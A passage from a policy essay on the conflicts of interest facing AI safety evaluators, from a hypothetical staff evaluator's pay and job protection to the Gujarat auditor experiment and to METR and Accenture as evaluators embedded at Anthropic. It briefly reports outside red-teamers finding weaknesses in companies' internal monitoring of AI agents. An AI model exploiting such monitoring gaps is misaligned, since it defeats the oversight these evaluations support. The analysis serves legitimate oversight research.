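The people who want the launch may also control Ruth's career. She could report to a committee of the board instead of the head of the product, but this would make a difference only if the committee wrote her performance review and set her pay as well as reading her reports. Boeing's certifiers have only part of this independence, because the regulator now approves their appointment but the company still sets their pay.

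Listed American companies already do something similar with their accounts. Since 2002, federal law has required a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors and to appoint and pay the outside auditor. The committee must also set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. No equivalent rule makes a committee responsible for the people who evaluate AI models.

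A board may be no more neutral than the managers it supervises. Anthropic wants the trustees who elect most of its directors to have no financial stake, but directors of listed companies usually receive part of their pay in shares. Because its founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Boards meet only a few times a year and rely on managers for most of what they know, so an evaluator with three weeks until a launch may have trouble getting their attention.

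Staff can also overpower a board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high valuation, threatened to leave. Within five days, the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him. The employees had other reasons to support him, including loyalty and anger at how little the board had explained. Still, a committee that stopped an important launch could face a similar revolt, and paying thirty evaluators in cash would not prevent it.

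Protection from dismissal deals with the largest sum in Ruth's inventory. The company could promise that only the board committee can dismiss her, that it will do so only for documented misconduct or poor work, and that she will receive two years' pay if it dismisses her for any other reason. In her case that is $1.2 million, which would cover the difference between her pay and what the government institute offers. The company would pay only if it dismissed somebody without one of those grounds, so the promise costs little as long as it prevents such dismissals.

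The formula for Ruth's personal threshold gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. If she gives a tenth of the weight to her own losses, she now speaks up at an 8.4% chance of danger. If job protection cut the damage that a false alarm does to her career from 3 units to 1, she would speak up at 5.9%. This is an improvement, but the public would still want to hear from her at 1%.

Protection from dismissal also makes it harder to remove evaluators who are incompetent or who really do mishandle secrets through carelessness. And a company can undermine the protection without dismissing anyone. It can give the interesting models to Ruth's successor, stop inviting Ruth to meetings or merge her team with another. But if OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had been entitled to a decision by an independent committee, there might at least be a finding about which rules they broke, instead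 of two incompatible accounts.

### The right to tell the government

California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) already gives Ruth some of this protection. It protects her and other safety staff at large developers when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it lists help with a biological weapon as an example. She can also report a breach of the law itself, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If her company's risk report misrepresented her results, she could report that without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

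Large developers must also give their safety staff a way to report anonymously inside the company, update those who report every month on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have punished her for other reasons even if she had not reported.

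The protection has gaps that matter to Ruth. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a court might not consider that a specific and substantial danger. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence by chance would not count as a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 also doesn't allow the state to stop a release. If management listens to Ruth, disagrees and launches the model without breaking any rule, she can report the danger, but the state's attorney general may have nothing to enforce.

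Federal law protects some evaluators indirectly. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained a clearer claim to this protection when its shares began trading, because an employee who believed the company was deceiving investors about the safety of its models could now report that as fraud. The Act wouldn't help an employee whose company had fully disclosed to investors a danger it had decided to accept.

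In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to close that gap. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, including when they report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the company has broken no other law. It would also bar employers from making workers sign these rights away. Such a law would help Ruth keep her job or win compensation for losing it, but a lawsuit can take years, and the next company she applied to would know that she had reported the last one.

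### Matching remedies to incentives

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay | Her personal stake in the share price, once she has sold her old shares | The cost of dismissal, her friendships and her belief in the company |
| Pledging shares to charity | Some of the wish to get rich | The wish for a high share price, which matching can strengthen |
| Declaring shares | Nothing directly, but it may lead her to choose cash if the company offers it | Every incentive, if she has no such choice |
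| Recusal | Her vote on the release | Her influence over the tests and the evidence |
| An unconflicted member with a veto | The power of shareholders to approve a launch by themselves | That member's dependence on evidence from conflicted staff |
| Reporting to a board committee | The product head's control of her pay and promotion | The directors' own shares and her colleagues' disapproval |
| Protection from dismissal, with severance pay | Most of the money she would lose if dismissed | Her stake in the share price and the risk that managers sideline her |
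| Whistleblower law | Some of the fear of punishment for reporting a grave danger | The equity she forfeits by resigning and the harm to her prospects elsewhere |

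## Bringing in outside evaluators and checking their incentives too

Ruth's company could bring in an evaluator who owns none of its shares and doesn't report to its managers. He may still hope the company will hire him again, which gives him a reason to reach conclusions it would like. Four economists tested how much this kind of incentive matters by changing who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

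### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant has chosen and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably reporting measurements they had not taken.

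The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use as evidence against polluters, and hardly read them.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new audit system for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, so the plant could no longer look for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, Duflo and colleagues also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks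 earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked readings at some plants that had stayed on the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading was unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6%. It also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants on the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

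Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since a firm that can measure smoke accurately at one plant can do it at another.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could undo the effect of higher fees by bribing the auditor, unless someone might check the auditor's readings. Back-checks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. And assigning auditors at random would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.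 Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have improved reporting further in the second year, but the evidence for that is not experimental.

AI evaluators, unlike Gujarat's auditors, are more likely to reach a convenient conclusion sincerely than to invent numbers. Paying them for accuracy may not reduce this bias much, because the mock litigants studied by Babcock and Loewenstein were paid for good predictions and still favoured their own side. A back-check could expose an error whether or not the evaluator knew about it, but only if there is something to measure again. For example, a second team could put Ruth's sixty questions to the model within ten days. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable can't be measured in this way, but the team could make its own judgement and compare it with the original.

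Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a polluting plant's electricity. More truthful audits would probably have done little to reduce air pollution if nobody had been able to act on them.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to work inside an AI company for as long as it is building models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders the kind of ongoing access an employee has, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei says these evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. He cites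 as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

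METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, began embedded work at the company in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

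Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company looks for expertise and independence in evaluators. Expertise includes understanding how tests of AI can go wrong. Independence means that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than the rule for Anthropic's own safety staff, who may hold shares. But a ban on equity would not have helped in Gujarat, where the auditors' conflict of interest came from wanting to be hired again.

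OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators the same month, and Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But outsiders have mostly come for short visits. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has also run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

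Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about which outside evaluators they give access to. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Attackers could steal much more of value from an evaluator with an employee's level of access.

### Who controls what the public reads

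Anthropic's control over METR's reports changed in the autumn of 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report for METR, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues had made the agreement to do this review before the new arrangement began. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

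A veto does not automatically make a favourable review less credible, because Anthropic has no reason to block a review in which METR finds a model safe. But a veto can hide unfavourable reviews, and readers can't tell a vetoed review from one that nobody commissioned. A string of published agreements is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator always agreed. The evaluator may also soften an unfavourable review so that the company will let it appear, which would mislead readers. There is no sign that Anthropic ever vetoed a METR review, but removing the veto makes both problems smaller.

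A company's right to redact can do almost as much damage when the evidence is sensitive. In November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on those redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

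Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains what METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report added. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its best estimate of the speedup was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

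Anthropic's public sentence could be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a doubling was the company's early-warning threshold, and a reader would worry more about a company probably at the threshold than about one somewhere below it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the difference without the private version, which makes this one of the better pieces of evidence that embedded access is worth having.

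Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. She accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and AI companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. She adds that outside scientists stand to be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from going faster.

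The November assessment fell well short of that standard. When Anthropic redacts most of the best evidence, readers have to rely on METR's testimony, so METR's own incentives matter much more.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be genuine. Explaining how it speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and a faster race would probably make everyone less safe. The reason is also convenient, because the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's published work, mainly about how they train models to behave and how they monitor them. A company could publish much more about those methods without revealing how it speeds up its research.

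Even METR's notes about redactions depend on its judgement. The published version of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* leaves out some interesting details that support its main claims, and doesn't specifically note these omissions. METR judged that the details didn't matter enough to its conclusions to need a note, and called that decision subjective. A second evaluator with the same access could read the removed material and say whether it agreed.

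### Applying Gujarat's changes to METR and Accenture

None of the evaluators at Anthropic works under all four of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested.

| Change | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers drew auditors at random | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic and Accenture agreed to work together |
| Payment from a central fund | The fund paid a flat fee | Donors pay, though AI companies supply free use of their models | The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each |
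| Back-checks | Other engineers repeated a fifth of the readings | None announced | None announced |
| Pay for accuracy | The most accurate auditors earned half as much again as the least accurate | None announced | None announced |

METR comes closest to financial independence, because it refuses cash from the companies it evaluates. But Anthropic still chose it, and choosing the evaluator can distort the result even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose five equally honest evaluators would pass 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of dangerous models, and each would pass 95% of safe ones. If one in ten models is dangerous, a model that passes a randomly assigned evaluator has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 3.4% if the company always picks the most lenient evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a list of approved evaluators and assigning one to each model at random.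 This seems feasible, since Anthropic already works with three evaluators.

Back-checks could also deter an evaluator from deliberately softening a report, but only if it had enough to lose. For example, a gentle report might bring an evaluation company $1 million of further work, while another team back-checks one report in five. If the back-check always exposed the softening, the company would have to lose more than $5 million when caught to make softening unprofitable. If a back-check exposed it only half the time, the loss would have to exceed $10 million. AI tests are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, so the penalties might have to be large. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, rightly stressed in remarks cited by EconoTimes that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

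Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's definition of independence. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help other companies use Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty found Claude too dangerous for businesses to use, Accenture would lose work it had trained thousands of people to do, whether or not it owned Anthropic shares.

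Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Having both as partners gives Accenture less reason to favour one over the other. It still has a reason not to alarm customers about AI in general, perhaps a stronger one than before.

Credit ratings offer some evidence about evaluators with this kind of business interest. The borrower usually pays the agency that rates its debt. One study Duflo and colleagues cite compared such an agency with one that investors pay, and found their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Another found that, within a single agency, a surveillance team judged complex debts more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. So Accenture might do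 better if Faculty's evaluators had managers and bonuses separate from those of the people who sell Claude, though the evaluators would still know that Accenture owns their employer.

Embedding can also weaken evaluators' impartiality, a problem the table leaves out. An evaluator who sits with the staff for a year will make friends, take in their assumptions and come to want their project to succeed. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. METR could rotate its six people, as Gujarat's rules required of audit firms, but it would lose some of the knowledge that made embedding them worthwhile, since a newcomer might need months to learn how Anthropic trains its models.

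### The case against METR's independence

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any powers it has. The essay appeared in September 2026, before METR's team moved in, and most of its factual claims are consistent with what METR says about itself.

METR disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies and the research centre they share. Gyges adds that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people he was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and that a similar history between his managers and theirs would also matter. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be a cheap way to find out how serious the ties are. The review might show that a few people have close friends at Anthropic, in which case METR could keep them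 off the Anthropic team, or that the ties are too common for that to work.

METR's size is also a limitation. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. Anthropic has about 5,300, or nearly 900 for each of the six people on the embedded team. But a small team can discover a lot by choosing where to look. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, like the later pair at OpenAI, found several new weaknesses. So six people can find problems, but they can't establish that there are none in the places they haven't looked.

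METR confirms that AI companies have given it tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that METR isn't completely independent if it refuses cash but accepts something worth millions of dollars. He has a point, since METR would have to buy the tokens if the companies stopped donating them. It could probably afford many of them, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

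Gyges also traces METR's money back to people who own part of Anthropic. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from donors who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it.

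These connections are closer than an auditor should be comfortable with, but their effect on METR's judgement is indirect. METR's staff don't get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, but its donors might, and METR might want to please them to get another grant. However, a donor who wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would have little reason to pay people to look for dangers in its models. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh, so METR could survive without it. The personal connections may matter more, because several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, and people who have worked together for years tend to share opinions about which companies deserve trust.

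Anthropic's ability to end METR's access is the most serious problem. METR can find another donor or buy tokens, but no one else can show it Anthropic's unpublished research. METR has written that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed its trial risk assessments earlier in 2026. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit". If this let a company withdraw without the public knowing, the finished report would cover only the companies that chose to stay.

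There is still good evidence that METR will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. In May 2026, METR wrote that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied. Both statements risked annoying the company, so they are stronger evidence of independence than praise would be. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest evaluator would say the same if the models were safe, but an evaluator afraid of losing access would probably also prefer to criticise the reasoning and accept the conclusion. It isn't yet possible to tell from the public record which kind of evaluator METR is, because it has never had to say publicly that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use.

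A partly captured evaluator can also be more useful than an uninformed one. In the earlier comparison of judges, which used invented figures, the embedded evaluator's "safe" was still better evidence of safety than the virologist's, even with a bias as large as the biggest gap in the forensic experiment. To argue that METR's judgement is less useful than an outsider's, Gyges would need to show that METR's ties bias it more than that, or that its access is poor.

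Gyges instead measures METR against a bank supervisor, who works for the government and can get people sent to prison. By comparison, METR has almost no power, and if legislators mistook it for a regulator, they might not bother to create a real one. Gyges accuses Amodei, without direct evidence, of intending this, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. METR had explicitly rejected the role in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that it never intended to claim that it had "audited anything" or provided meaningful oversight, and that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation. That statement referred to early trials on GPT-4 and Claude, long before METR's staff had desks at Anthropic. It would be useful for METR to issue a new statement about what its embedded team can and can't do.

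### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Under a common fund, Anthropic would no longer choose and pay its own evaluators. Every large AI company could pay a levy fixed in advance, and an administrator could use the money to assign evaluators and back-check their work. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, since Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years through its partnership with Accenture, or about $200 million a year, and METR raised little more than a third of that in six months. If Anthropic paid the same amount into a fund, evaluators would have much less reason to please Anthropic in particular.

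Evaluators paid from a shared fund could still have a reason to please the industry. If the companies appointed the fund's administrator, they might all prefer lenient evaluators, and the administrator could recognize this preference without being bribed. In their Gujarat study, Duflo and colleagues raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so they did not test a fund run by the plants. Companies that benefit from choosing their own evaluators rarely give up that choice voluntarily, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, anywhere, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

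*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a more modest form of cooperation, in which AI companies would give their private tests to outside organisations to run. These organisations would share the results without revealing the questions. Until they exist, the companies could agree on common methods for running public tests and sign a joint report of the scores. This would make it harder for each company to choose whichever method made its own model look best, although the companies would still be choosing the methods together.

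The proposal's precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because a good rating is valuable to them. The comparison works best for dangers that customers care about, such as a model that deletes their files. A car buyer wants to survive a crash, but a company buying an AI model may not pay much more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. An AI developer that expected a poor rating on that risk could stay out of a voluntary scheme without losing many sales. Testing for catastrophic risks would probably have to be compulsory.

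### Evaluators who work for the government

A government could also employ the evaluators itself and legally require AI companies to let them in. The same law could allow the government to block a model that the evaluators judged dangerous, or make developers liable for the harm their models do to other people.

Government evaluators would solve the problem of revocable access. If Ruth's company disliked a finding, it could argue with the government evaluator at the next desk, but it couldn't cancel his pass. He wouldn't need the company to hire him again, and the government could act on his findings, as Gujarat's regulator did. He would also resemble the bank supervisors Amodei cited more closely than METR does.

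Public funding does not guarantee that evaluators are independent. When the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw Boeing, its managers sometimes sided with the company against the agency's own specialists. A government may also want its country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, or want to use their models itself, and an evaluator's superiors could pressure him for either reason. Officials could also be too cautious if they fear blame for a disaster as much as the Friedmans thought drug regulators did. The law could protect evaluators from some of this pressure by letting them publish their findings without a minister's or company's approval, except for details that would help somebody cause harm.

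The difference in pay creates another conflict of interest. Suppose the government evaluator earns $200,000 a year, while Ruth, at the next desk, earns $800,000. If he thinks getting on with her managers would raise his chance of a similar job by ten percentage points, their goodwill is worth an expected $60,000 a year to him. The government could make him wait two years before joining a company he had evaluated, as some public bodies do with officials who move into industry. It might also have to pay him more, since people who can evaluate these models already have offers from the companies that build them.
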